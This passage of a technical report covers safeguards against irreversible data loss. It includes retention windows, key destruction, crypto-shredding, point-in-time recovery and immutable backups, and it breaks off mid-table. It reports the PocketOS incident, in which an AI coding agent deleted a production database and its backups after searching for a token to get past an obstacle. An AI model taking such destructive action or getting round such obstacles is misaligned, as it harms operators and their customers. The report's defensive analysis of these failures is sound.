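Accounts of the outcome conflict largely because they describe different days. Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The billing system kept charging some recent clients whose accounts were missing from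 the restored database.

Reports of heavy loss match that stage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data were gone. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public log of AI incidents, recorded "significant data loss". But Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data". Both companies also confirmed the restoration to ABC News, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026).

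The later accounts are more reliable because the person who first reported the loss also reported the recovery. A small amount of data may still have been missing, since PC Gamer describes what Railway recovered as a more recent backup, and any backup omits changes made after it. PocketOS would also have had to combine the recovered records with whatever its customers had entered since Saturday. But it did not permanently lose three months of reservations, although many summaries still repeat that claim.

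In explaining the recovery, Abdelwahab does not specify which backup the staff restored. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab also writes that the delete call made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that they may have survived too.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after the two men made contact. Crane had appealed to Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so nearly all of the delay was spent reaching someone who could act and finding out what could be recovered. Under this report's definition of reversibility, the deletion was reversible for Railway but irreversible for PocketOS, which had no access to a copy of the recent data.

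Other customers could not count on the same result. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) had asked Railway for help after making the same call. The customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached to it, and the customer had deleted the wrong one. An employee replied that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) later justified new guards partly by contrasting people with agents: "A human hesitates before a bad command." But antjanlaban's request describes the same error and does not mention an agent.

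After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to calls through the cloud interface and also began delaying the erasure of a volume's backups. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the change for volumes. Abdelwahab also promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Crane had complained that every token gave full control of the account. Abdelwahab disputes this, listing tokens that cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. A token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent out of production, regardless of its reasoning about the task.

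Abdelwahab wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is true of the delete command but not of wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. On 7 May, after the change, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had replaced a production volume by mistake. The reply offered the 48-hour window if the customer had deleted the old volume, but "no path forward" if they had wiped it. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* gives less assurance about deletion than Abdelwahab did, advising customers that only copies they have exported themselves survive the loss of a volume or project. Customers should therefore keep a separate copy.

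The delay would have protected PocketOS better than the other guards. Neither a dashboard prompt nor Terraform's prevent_destroy would have stopped the agent, because it used neither the dashboard nor Terraform. Deletion protection would have blocked the call, but an account-wide token could normally turn it off, and the agent had already searched for a token to get past one obstacle. A lock would have worked only if the token lacked permission to remove it. With the 48-hour delay, the database would still have gone offline, but Crane noticed almost at once and could have restored it that afternoon with the emailed link.

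### Choosing a retention window

A two-day recovery window would have been ample for PocketOS because the deletion took down the whole service, but other mistakes stay hidden for longer. One way to choose a window is to estimate how long mistakes take to surface and then work out how many would surface after a given window has closed.

As an illustration, suppose that the time $T$ until someone notices a mistaken deletion follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $\mu$ days. This means that a mistake nobody has noticed yet is as likely to surface tomorrow as it was on the first day. The share of mistakes that surface after a window of $W$ days has closed is

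$$P(T > W) = e^{-W/\mu}.$$

If the time to notice a mistaken deletion is exponentially distributed with a mean of five days, a 48-hour recovery window closes too early for about 67 percent of mistakes, a 7-day window for about 25 percent ($e^{-1.4}$), and a 30-day window for about 0.25 percent ($e^{-6}$).

A longer window costs more because it uses more storage. An organisation that deletes $D$ gigabytes a day and keeps each gigabyte for $W$ days always holds about $DW$ gigabytes of deleted data. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for its storage buckets. At that price, an organisation that deletes 100 gigabytes a day would pay $10.50 a month for a 7-day window and $45 for a 30-day one.

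If $c$ is the monthly price per gigabyte, $m$ the number of mistaken deletions per month and $L$ the average loss when one surfaces too late, the expected monthly cost of a window is

$$K(W) = cDW + mL\,e^{-W/\mu}.$$

The first term rises with the length of the window and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest window:

$$W^* = \mu \ln\!\left(\frac{mL}{\mu c D}\right).$$

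With one mistaken deletion a year and a loss of $50,000 each time, $W^*$ is about 32 days. If storage cost ten times as much, as fast disks might, $W^*$ would fall to about 20 days. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in the estimated loss changes $W^*$ by only eleven or twelve days, so a rough estimate is good enough.

The shape of the distribution matters more. Suppose instead that nine out of ten mistakes affect data in constant use and surface after one day on average, while the tenth affects data people rarely need and surfaces after 41 days on average. The overall mean is still five days, but if both groups follow exponential distributions, the results are very different.

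| Window | Surface too late, single exponential | Surface too late, mixture | Monthly storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 67% | 22% | $3 |
| 7 days | 25% | 8.5% | $10.50 |
| 30 days | 0.25% | 4.8% | $45 |
| 90 days | Under 0.001% | 1.1% | $135 |

Under the mixture, a 30-day window misses about nineteen times as many mistakes as the simple model predicts. An organisation that knows only its average detection time could easily choose too short a window. It would do better to ask how long each store of data could be missing before anyone tried to use it. If only a monthly invoicing job reads a table, the window should be at least 31 days plus a week or so for someone to investigate the failed job and recover the table. Data used once a year may be better protected by a separate archive than by a window of more than a year, especially where the law requires the organisation to erase personal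 data sooner.

People can also miss a short recovery window because they are away when it closes. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho had not used Railway for a few months and remembered two volumes one day after their deletion date. The reply was that the date was "a hard cutoff" and the data was permanently gone.

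### Habit and attention

A common objection to guards on deletion is that people stop noticing them. An engineer who deletes ten test disks a day soon types each name without reading it. A team that rebuilds its test databases every night will write a script that switches off deletion protection before each run, and someone may later copy that script for use in production. A confirmation prompt can also miss the actual mistake. Confirming an intention to delete a volume would not have helped antjanlaban, who did intend to delete one but was wrong about which volume held the data.

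The usual reply is that a delay works without anyone's attention. It is the same length for a careful engineer, a tired one and an agent that confirms everything. Under the exponential model, if a prompt stops a share $q$ of mistakes, the share that gets through and is noticed only after the window closes is $(1-q)e^{-W/\mu}$. Removing the prompt and lengthening the window by $\mu \ln\frac{1}{1-q}$ days would have the same effect. If mistakes take five days on average to notice, a prompt that stops half of them is equivalent to about three and a half extra days. If people confirm out of habit and the prompt stops only a tenth, it is equivalent to about half a day.

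A delay before erasure helps even if nobody is paying attention when the data is deleted, but somebody has to notice the deletion before the retention window closes. Hiding the data immediately makes this more likely, because programs that depend on it begin to fail and people investigate. If nothing reads the data, the only warning may be an email. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon points out that a volume that isn't attached to a service does not even appear in Railway's dashboard. An organisation can compensate by reviewing everything awaiting erasure each week, if its retention window is longer than a week.

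Prompts and locks are still useful for the few commands that can bypass the deletion delay, such as emptying the trash, shortening the retention window, wiping a volume or closing the parent account. Engineers rarely need these commands, so they are less likely to confirm them out of habit. Routine deletions don't need a prompt because they can be undone during the delay.

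## Protecting encryption keys from destruction

A mistaken deletion usually destroys one disk or one table, which can be restored from a separate copy. Losing an encryption key can make the original and all its copies unreadable, even though every file is still in place. The large cloud providers therefore delay key destruction, by default for 30 or 90 days. But organisations also destroy keys deliberately, because this can be the only practical way to erase one person's data from old backups.

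### How losing a small key can destroy a whole archive

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, whether it protects one letter or a whole data centre. Someone who has lost the key could in theory try every possible key, but there are $2^{256}$ of them. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need more than $10^{51}$ years on average to find the right one.

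Destroying an encryption key also makes any backups that depend on it unreadable. Backups often share a key with the original, since a snapshot of an encrypted disk holds the same ciphertext as the disk. An organisation could lose copies in three countries with one command. The requirement for a tested, independent copy must cover keys too, because a copy is not independent if one credential can destroy the key to both it and the original.

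Providers usually arrange keys in a hierarchy. A program encrypts each disk or database with its own data key, then has the provider's key service encrypt that data key under a master key. The program stores the encrypted data key beside the data, while the master key normally stays inside the service. To read the data, the program sends the encrypted data key to the service, which returns it decrypted. The customer then has one key to keep secret instead of thousands, but destroying the master key makes every data key under it useless. The customer may not know how much data would become unreadable. AWS neither stores the ciphertexts nor counts them, so customers have to use records of a key's past use to work out what it protects.

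Using several master keys limits the damage from destroying one by mistake. Suppose a company spreads its data evenly over $k$ master keys, each with an independent chance $p$ of mistaken destruction in a year. The expected share of data lost is $p$ for any number of keys, but the chance of losing everything is $p^k$, and the chance of losing something is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 0.1 percent, a company with one key has a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything. With twenty keys, it has about a 2 percent chance of losing some data, almost always a twentieth of the total, and practically no chance of losing it all. Most companies would prefer the second risk. The benefit disappears if one agent has permission to destroy all twenty keys.

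The loss can also stay hidden. A running server may hold a usable data key in memory, and AWS notes that destroying the master key does not affect the server until it next needs the key service to decrypt the data key. A database could run normally for weeks after the master key is destroyed and then fail to start after a routine reboot.

### Waiting periods and purge protection

All three large providers hold a deleted key for a period before erasing it, much like the soft delete described earlier. The periods below come from AWS, Google Cloud's *Key version states* and Microsoft.

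| Service | Minimum | Default | Maximum | When the customer sets the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days | When scheduling the deletion |
| Google Cloud KMS | 24 hours, or none for import-only keys | 30 days | 120 days | When creating the key |
| Azure Key Vault | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days | When creating the vault that holds the keys |

The last column matters if an agent acts hastily. On AWS, whoever schedules the deletion chooses the wait, so an agent can choose seven days. On Google Cloud and Azure, nobody can shorten the wait once the key or vault exists. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* also describes how an organisation can set a minimum wait for new keys in its projects and require users to disable a key before scheduling its destruction.

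Azure's soft delete is always on, but its long default wait is binding only with purge protection, which is off by default. When purge protection is on, nobody can override the wait, including Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. Without it, anyone with permission to purge can permanently erase a deleted vault at once, just as Roboflow's users can empty their trash. Most Azure services that use the vault's keys, such as its storage service, require purge protection. The customers most at risk are therefore those whose own programs use the keys, since nothing forces them to turn the setting on.

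Disabling a key is safer than scheduling its destruction. Both block new uses of the key, but a disabled key has no erasure date and the customer can enable it again at any time. AWS recommends disabling a key when customers are unsure whether they still need it. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling the key and then watching the logs for programs that fail. The same check helps with rotation, the routine replacement of a key by a new version, because the old version is still needed to read any data encrypted before the change and not re-encrypted since.

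A waiting period reveals a mistake only if something tries to use the key before the period ends. If a job uses the key every $P$ days, and someone schedules the deletion at a random moment, the chance that the job runs during a wait of $W$ days is $\min(W/P, 1)$. A 30-day wait has about a one-in-three chance of including a run of a quarterly job and a one-in-twelve chance for a yearly one. Even Google's maximum of 120 days would include a run of the yearly job only a third of the time. For a quarterly process, Google Cloud advises keeping the key disabled until the process has completed successfully. Keys to old backups are harder to test this way, because nobody may need them until the original data is lost.

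Alerts make it more likely that someone notices a failed attempt to use a key awaiting deletion. AWS can send such alerts, but only if customers configure them. Before a customer schedules a key's deletion, the AWS console also shows when the key was last used. Google Cloud offers an alert when someone schedules a key for destruction, and a tracking page that lists the resources each key protects. Google cautions that its checks can't guarantee that a key is no longer needed.

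The alarms cannot detect outsiders encrypting messages with their own copies of a public key. In public-key encryption, anyone may hold the public key, which encrypts messages, but only the private key can decrypt them. After AWS deletes the private key, outsiders can go on encrypting messages, with no warning that nobody will ever be able to read them.

Customers who generate their own encryption keys and import them into a cloud service may not be able to recover their data from a private copy of the key. Google Cloud can restore a destroyed imported key if the customer imports the same key material again. On AWS, this works if the customer deleted only the imported material. If they deleted the whole master key, and it was an ordinary symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, the data is lost even if they still have the material. AWS ties each ciphertext to one particular master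 key, so a new master key made from the same material cannot decrypt it.

### An election that nobody could count

These safeguards do not cover keys that people keep themselves. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, could not recover the result of its election because such a key was lost. Members were choosing three directors and four officers through Helios, an online voting system that keeps individual votes secret.

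Helios encrypts each ballot and combines the encrypted ballots. The election's trustees then use their keys to decrypt only the total, as IACR's *About the Helios System* explains. IACR had three trustees, the members of its election committee, and required all three to take part in the decryption, so no two of them could read individual votes or learn the result without the third.

Two trustees supplied their part of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost their private key, so nobody could count the ballots, although they were intact. On 21 November, IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and voided the election. A new vote with the same candidates and electoral roll began that day and was due to run until 20 December.

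For the new vote, IACR required only two of the three keys and defined a procedure for handling them, according to heise online's *WTF*. DIGIT reported that Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost his key.

A secret can be split among three trustees so that any two can recover it but none can find it alone. For example, someone whose secret is 7 can choose a straight line with height 7 at $x = 0$, such as $y = 7 + 4x$, and give the trustees its heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third trustees can calculate that the line rises by 4 per step, so its height at zero is 7. One trustee alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line with any starting height can pass through that trustee's point. Real systems use very large numbers, and trustees in a Helios election each decrypt part of the result instead of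 assembling one key.

Lowering the threshold makes collusion easier. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2 percent chance of losing their key and a 2 percent chance of being willing to conspire.

| Keys required | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that enough trustees would conspire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |

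In this example, IACR's change makes a lock-out about fifty times less likely but a successful conspiracy about 150 times more likely. A reader of security writer Schneier's post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* asked whether the new rule gives up the protection against two colluding trustees, and it does. Requiring three keys out of five would have kept that protection and also allowed for two lost keys, but IACR would have needed two more trustees.

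The second election was compensation, since IACR obtained a result without recovering the result of the first. Most organisations could not do the same, because they cannot recreate their data as easily. A bank, for example, cannot ask its customers to repeat ten years of transactions.

### Destroying keys on purpose

Crypto-shredding means deliberately destroying a key so that every copy of the data encrypted with it becomes unreadable. It is a standard way to clear encrypted disks before discarding them, because erasing a key is much quicker than overwriting a whole disk.

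The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the technique cryptographic erase. Its current guidance is the second revision of SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced the 2014 edition. According to NIST (2025), the new edition mostly refers readers to outside standards for other techniques but expands the advice on cryptographic erase. It covers more types of key, explains how to erase the key itself, and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. The last point matters to cloud customers, who cannot inspect the provider's machines to confirm that a key is gone.

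Privacy law creates a second use. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data in some cases, such as when it no longer needs the data. The organisation must erase the data without undue delay, and Article 12 normally gives it one month to tell the person what it has done. Article 17 has no general exception for backups, but many organisations keep backups that nobody can edit, so that an attacker or a careless administrator cannot damage them.

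Crypto-shredding can reconcile backups with deletion if each person's data has its own key. Suppose a shop encrypts the records of each of its 100,000 customers under a separate 32-byte key. The keys take up only 3.2 megabytes in total. The shop keeps uneditable backups of the records for five years, but it backs up the keys separately and keeps each key backup for only 14 days.

On 1 March a customer asks the shop to erase her data. The shop disables her key, waits seven days in case of a mistake, and erases the key on 8 March. The last backup of her key expires on 22 March. After that, nobody can read her records, although five years of backups still contain them.

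If the wait is $w$ days and the shop keeps key backups for $b$ days, it can reverse a mistaken erasure for $w + b$ days. The customer's data remains readable for the same period. A longer period gives more protection against accidents but makes it harder to comply with privacy law. The shop's 21 days fit within a month, but a 90-day wait would not.

Providers may also keep copies of a key after the customer deletes it. Google Cloud may take up to 45 days after a key's destruction to remove it from all its systems, although the customer can't recover it during that time. With the default wait before destruction, key material could remain for up to 75 days after the request. AWS does not remove deleted keys from the backups of CloudHSM, its dedicated key hardware service, so customers have to find and delete those backups themselves.

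Crypto-shredding also misses backups made before the shop began using separate keys, and data that left the encrypted store, such as an exported spreadsheet. Its legal status is somewhat uncertain, because Article 17 doesn't define erasure or mention encryption. An organisation that relies on the method is assuming that regulators and courts will treat unreadable data as erased.

### What a rule against irreversible acts can require

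A flat ban on irreversible acts would stop the shop from making a deletion the law requires. Refusing to delete is usually the safe choice, but here it could also cause permanent harm, because the shop cannot undo the disclosure if someone steals the old backups and can read them.

Other laws require organisations to keep data. Google Cloud warns that destroying a key before a mandatory retention period ends may break the rules, and Article 17 exempts data from erasure if an organisation is legally required to process it. A gate on key destruction must therefore check whether a recorded erasure request exists and whether a retention duty applies.

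The rule can be stricter for master keys than for keys that belong to one person. No single customer's request requires the shop to destroy a master key, so the shop could forbid AI agents to schedule a master key's destruction or to close the cloud account, which on AWS makes the keys inaccessible. Agents could still disable a master key, although this may cause an outage. People would handle the rare retirement of a master key by disabling it for a full cycle of use and re-encrypting anything that still depended on it.

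Even a complete ban on key destruction would not have saved IACR's election, because the trustee lost the key by mistake. To guard against accidental loss, an organisation needs to require that it can still obtain each important key after losing any one copy or any one person's share.

Keys for individual customers need a different limit, because the shop must erase some of them routinely. It could let an agent erase at most 20 keys a day, each only when a matching request exists. Ray showed that a gate can enforce policies like this daily cap exactly. The provider's waiting periods apply only to the master key. Customer keys are ordinary records in the shop's database, so the shop has to enforce the seven-day wait itself. With these limits, an agent that erased the wrong keys for a week would affect at most 140 of the 100,000 customers, and the shop would still have two weeks to restore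 the first keys erased.

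## Limiting what an overwrite can destroy

When a program replaces a customer's address with a wrong one, the old address is lost just as if the program had deleted it, unless the system kept a copy. The mistake is easy to miss because every record stays readable and nothing fails. If an agent instead erases the wrong encryption key, the customer's records become unreadable and someone will probably notice.

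### Why overwrites are hard to fence off

Most organisations could go a day without deleting data but not without overwriting it, because a database overwrites something whenever a customer changes address or a parcel leaves the warehouse. Requiring approval for each of these changes would stop the business. Checking them would also achieve little, since a command that sets a postcode to the wrong value looks just like one that sets it to the right value.

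A limit on the volume of overwrites can catch sudden mistakes but miss gradual ones. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects its services' data, distinguishes sudden losses, such as a million rows shrinking to ten within a minute, from gradual ones, such as ten rows lost each minute for several weeks. Google suggests an alert when deletions reach an extreme rate, such as ten times a level they rarely exceeded in the past. A similar alert on overwrites would catch a command that reset every address at once. It would miss a faulty program that added ten bad changes an hour to a hundred good ones, because the total would rise by only a tenth.

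Gradual corruption is also the hardest to repair. Google reviewed 19 of its own data recoveries, and the most difficult ones involved low-grade corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks or months after releasing the faulty software. Slides from a 2021 engineering conference, published by USENIX, use the term "slow bleed" for this kind of failure, in which other systems keep reading the bad data and the daily damage is too small to notice.

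Meanwhile the bad data spreads. Replicas copy a wrong postcode within seconds, and every later backup includes it. Another program may use it to calculate a delivery charge, which stays wrong after someone corrects the postcode.

Google looks for data errors with validators, programs that regularly check whether stored data is consistent. One compares the files in Google Drive with the folder listings that should contain them. Gmail's validators find inconsistencies within 24 hours, but they use a significant part of its computing capacity. Google advises checking only for errors that would be disastrous to users, because engineers abandon a validator that repeatedly flags legitimate changes. Even a good validator may miss a wrong value that looks valid, such as a real postcode for a different street.

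### How systems keep the old values

Since a gate cannot recognise most bad overwrites, the main protection is to keep the data they replace. Object versioning does this for whole files. With versioning on, saving a file under an existing name in Amazon's S3 storage service adds a new version and keeps the old one, as AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains. Versioning is off by default, and each version is a complete copy, so a 2-gigabyte file that a program rewrites every hour adds 48 gigabytes a day. Anyone with the right permission can also permanently delete a version by giving its identifier. Customers can require a second form of authentication for this, which is worth doing because, as AWS warns, nobody can recover a deleted version.

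Databases change too many small records for this to be practical, so they log the changes instead. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how a widely used database does it. PostgreSQL records every change in a write-ahead log, originally so that it could recover from a crash. An operator can use the same log to return to a chosen moment:

1. Make a base backup, a full copy of the database's files. The database can keep running, because the log will correct any inconsistency in the copy.
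2. Archive the log. PostgreSQL hands over each segment, normally 16 megabytes, as it fills up.
3. After a mistake, restore the base backup and replay the archived log from that point.
4. Stop the replay just before the mistake.

This method, called point-in-time recovery, restores every database on the server together, so an operator cannot rewind just one table. Replay takes longer the older the base backup is, and it needs an unbroken series of log segments. A gap can arise if two servers send their logs to the same folder and one overwrites the other's files. PostgreSQL's documentation therefore recommends an archiving command that refuses to replace an existing file. The command must also report the refusal as a failure, because PostgreSQL discards its own copy of a segment once the command reports success. One common version of the Unix copy command can skip the copy and still report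 success, so the segment is lost.

Many snapshots save space through a method called copy-on-write. Suppose a disk holds 1,000 blocks of data. A new snapshot needs almost no space, because it shares all its blocks with the live disk. When a program changes a block, the system keeps the old contents for the snapshot and stores the new contents separately. After changes to 50 different blocks, the snapshot takes up 50 blocks. If a faulty program rewrites the entire disk, the snapshot takes up 1,000. Snapshots are quick to make and restore, but Google notes that they compete with live data for storage and save less space the faster the data changes. They also can't restore the disk to its state at a moment between two snapshots.

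### A mistake that lasts from Monday to Thursday

Suppose that customers and staff make 100 correct changes an hour to a shop's database, day and night. At noon on Monday, the shop installs a program to tidy up addresses. The program mistakenly replaces ten correct postcodes an hour with wrong ones, each belonging to a different customer. A driver complains at noon on Thursday, and staff switch the program off. In 72 hours, it has corrupted 720 postcodes, while people have made 7,200 correct changes.

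The shop makes a full backup at 00:00 every day and archives its log.

| State that staff restore | Postcodes repaired | Correct changes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Backup from 00:00 on Thursday | 120 | 1,200 |
| Backup from 00:00 on Monday | 720 | 8,400 |
| Noon on Monday, using Monday's backup and the log | 720 | 7,200 |

Thursday's backup repairs only the postcodes corrupted since midnight, because it already contains the other 600 errors. Point-in-time recovery repairs all the corrupted postcodes but discards ten correct changes for each one. The ratio would be the same after an hour or a month, since good and bad changes accumulate at steady rates. A full restore is worthwhile only if a wrong postcode does more harm than losing ten correct changes, some of which are orders that customers have paid for.

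If the shop kept only its three latest backups, it could not repair all the postcodes this way. It would have erased Monday's backup at 00:00 on Thursday, twelve hours before the driver complained. The log would not help, because it can only be replayed forwards and every remaining base backup would already contain errors. A safety limit for overwrites should therefore require the shop to keep clean backups and logs for longer than it usually takes to notice corruption, and forbid agents from deleting them sooner.

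Staff can avoid most of the loss by restoring Monday's state into a separate database and copying back only the damaged postcodes. Comparing the two databases will also turn up customers who have moved. If 30 of the 720 customers have already corrected their own postcodes, some may have entered a new address, and copying back the old postcode would overwrite the new one. Staff should therefore replace a postcode only if it still has the wrong value that the program wrote.

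*NoSQL Undo*, by Matos and Correia, describes a tool that automates this kind of selective repair for MongoDB, a database that stores records as documents. An administrator selects the faulty operations in the log, and the tool can remove their effects in two ways. Full recovery loads a snapshot from before the first faulty operation and reruns the log without the faulty ones. Focused recovery reruns only the histories of the affected documents, then replaces those documents in the live database. Undoing a single operation took about 700 seconds with full recovery and about one second with focused recovery. At around 5,000 operations, the two methods took about the same time.

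Both methods require the administrator to pause the database. Keeping a separate copy of the log slowed the database by 6 to 8 percent when it handled requests in parallel, and by 20 to 30 percent when it handled them one at a time. After the tests, the log copy took up 120 megabytes and the database 100. The harder problem is finding the faulty operations among millions of others. Matos and Correia suggest using software that flags suspicious requests. Such software might identify an attack but would probably not flag a tidying program that writes plausible postcodes.

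### Replaying what users asked for

A database log cannot restore something that never reached the database. If a badly configured mail server rejects a message, the server's logs may not contain it. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, dealt with this by recording users' requests before the server handled them. Their system, Operator Undo, places a proxy between an ordinary mail server and its users. The proxy records each request as a "verb" that describes what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message. Thirteen verbs cover the common ways of delivering, reading and organising mail. The system also gives each message a permanent identifier, because the mail protocol's own message numbers can change.

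Suppose an operator installs a spam filter that discards invoices. She would recover in three steps:

1. Rewind. The system restores all its stored data, including the operating system, to a point before she installed the filter.
2. Repair. She corrects the filter. She could also make any other change, even replacing the mail program.
3. Replay. The system carries out the recorded verbs again, so the repaired server delivers the invoices and repeats what users did with their other mail.

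An operator who rewinds the whole system doesn't have to know what the fault damaged. Replaying requests instead of copying back old results keeps the fault from returning.

In Brown and Patterson's test with a simulated workload for 10,000 users, the system added 484 milliseconds to the median session for reading mail and 141 milliseconds to the median delivery. They estimated that the log would grow by 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users, excluding useless data written because of a bug. At that rate, a 120-gigabyte disk would hold about three and a half weeks of requests for all 10,000 users.

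Recovery was much slower. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, and replay processed requests only 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at peak load. Replaying three days of constant peak traffic would take about 55 hours. Until recovery finishes, the system holds new deliveries, and users can read their mail but not change it. Brown and Patterson attributed most of the replay delay to opening and closing a connection for every verb, an overhead that better software could reduce.

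Replay can also contradict what users have already seen. A message that someone has read might disappear because the repaired filter now removes it. To detect this, the system stores a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. It ignores messages that appear for the first time, since recovering them is the purpose of the repair. If something has changed or vanished, the system leaves an apology and explanation in the user's mailbox. If a replayed request needs a folder that no longer exists, the system creates a substitute under "Lost&Found".

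A repair may alter content that later decisions depended on. For example, a user may have deleted a message because of text that the repair then changed. The system normally cancels the deletion and tells the user, who can delete the message again. This creates some extra work but avoids destroying a message the user might now want.

Rejected mail needs different treatment because the sender is outside the system. Operator Undo immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed but that the system will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator fixes the fault in that time, the message arrives. After the final rejection, a replay will not deliver the message, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection.

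Operator Undo was a prototype, and Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether it helped real operators. Its verbs leave out administrative tasks such as creating accounts, so after a rewind to Monday, an operator would have to recreate Tuesday's new accounts by hand. A similar system for the shop would replay customers' orders without the tidying program's changes, but only if the orders passed through its proxy.

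### When somebody has worked on the data since

Restoring a single file or table seems much easier than restoring a whole mail service, but it can also erase later work, as in the file trials by Waghmare and Sufi described earlier. Those 48 trials, published in November 2026, compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four short text files. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones. Each result below was the same for all four files.

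| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original recovered | Original recovered | Original recovered |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

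In the remaining 12 trials, the system could not save the original beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit.

Git keeps every committed version, but restoring one can still go wrong. Waghmare and Sufi successfully undid ordinary commits with a soft reset, which moves a branch back to an earlier commit without touching the files. The exception, noted earlier, was a commit made during an unfinished merge. The reset lost the markers that record the merge, so Git would treat the next commit as ordinary work instead of the joining of two branches. In another scenario, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. The command to step back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Waghmare and Sufi prevented this by adding a check that the agent's commit was still the latest.

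In a SQLite experiment, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but destroyed the new row. Undoing a change to an existing row worked better when the undo command restored the saved old value only if the row still held the agent's value. If someone else had changed the row, the command did nothing. The shop needs the same condition for its postcodes.

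These tests were small and artificial, with four files for each file scenario and two sets of data for each Git or SQLite scenario. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to look for problems, so the results do not measure how often restorations go wrong in practice. People and agents also took turns writing, so the experiments did not cover someone changing a row between the check and the restoration, which could happen on a busy system.

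### Protecting the present state from a restore

A restore is an overwrite, often a larger one than the mistake it is meant to repair. In the shop example, restoring Monday's midnight backup over the live database would wipe out 8,400 correct changes, although the command does not mention deletion. A gate should therefore treat a restore as deleting everything written since the restore point. An AI agent with permission to restore backups can do as much damage as one with permission to delete records.

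Storage systems often offer a safe and an unsafe way to restore an earlier version. AWS's *Restoring previous versions* describes two methods for S3. Copying the old version back under the same name makes it current and keeps every other version. Permanently deleting the current version also brings back the old one, but the deleted version can't be recovered. An agent should have permission only for the copying method.

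Brown and Patterson's storage machine could restore a snapshot in about eight seconds, but this destroyed all later snapshots. They had to build their own method, which took a new snapshot of the current state and then copied the old files over the current ones, so that an operator could reverse the rewind. As a result, rewinding took almost ten minutes.

The PostgreSQL manual advises stopping the server and, if there is enough space, copying the whole existing data directory before restoring anything. Pigsty's *How PITR Works* says that after a recovery, the database records new changes on a separate "timeline" and does not overwrite the old timeline's log files. An operator who stops the replay at the wrong moment can therefore use the old log to try again.

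The shop should keep the copy of the present state as long as any other history, since people may take days to discover that a restore discarded something. The copy also takes up space, and an operator who finds the disk full during an outage will be tempted to skip making it. The shop should therefore reserve storage for a second full copy of its database, or restore into a new database and leave the damaged one untouched until staff have compared the two.

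## Keeping backups that no operator or agent can erase

Whoever can delete the live data can often delete its old versions, logs and snapshots too. At PocketOS, a single call made a volume and its backups unavailable. An organisation can guard against this by keeping at least one copy that nobody can destroy with everyday credentials. The copy may be an immutable backup, which nobody can change or erase before a set date, or an offline backup, which nobody can reach over the network from the system it protects.

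Ransomware is another reason to keep backups that no operator or agent can erase. It is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's data so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. A victim with good backups has much less reason to pay, so attackers often target the backups too. The law firm DAC Beachcroft often sees this in its cases, and regards connected cloud copies as more exposed than physical ones. Measures against an attacker who has stolen an access token also work against a careless agent that holds the same token.

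### Three kinds of separation

A time lock blocks deletion of a backup until a set date. A backup in a separate account requires credentials that the main system's operators and programs do not have. A backup can also be kept on a tape or drive that is physically disconnected.

| Separation | Mistaken command | Stolen administrator account | Provider's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lock, same account | Copy survives | Copy survives if the administrator cannot lift the lock or close the account | Copy may disappear with the account |
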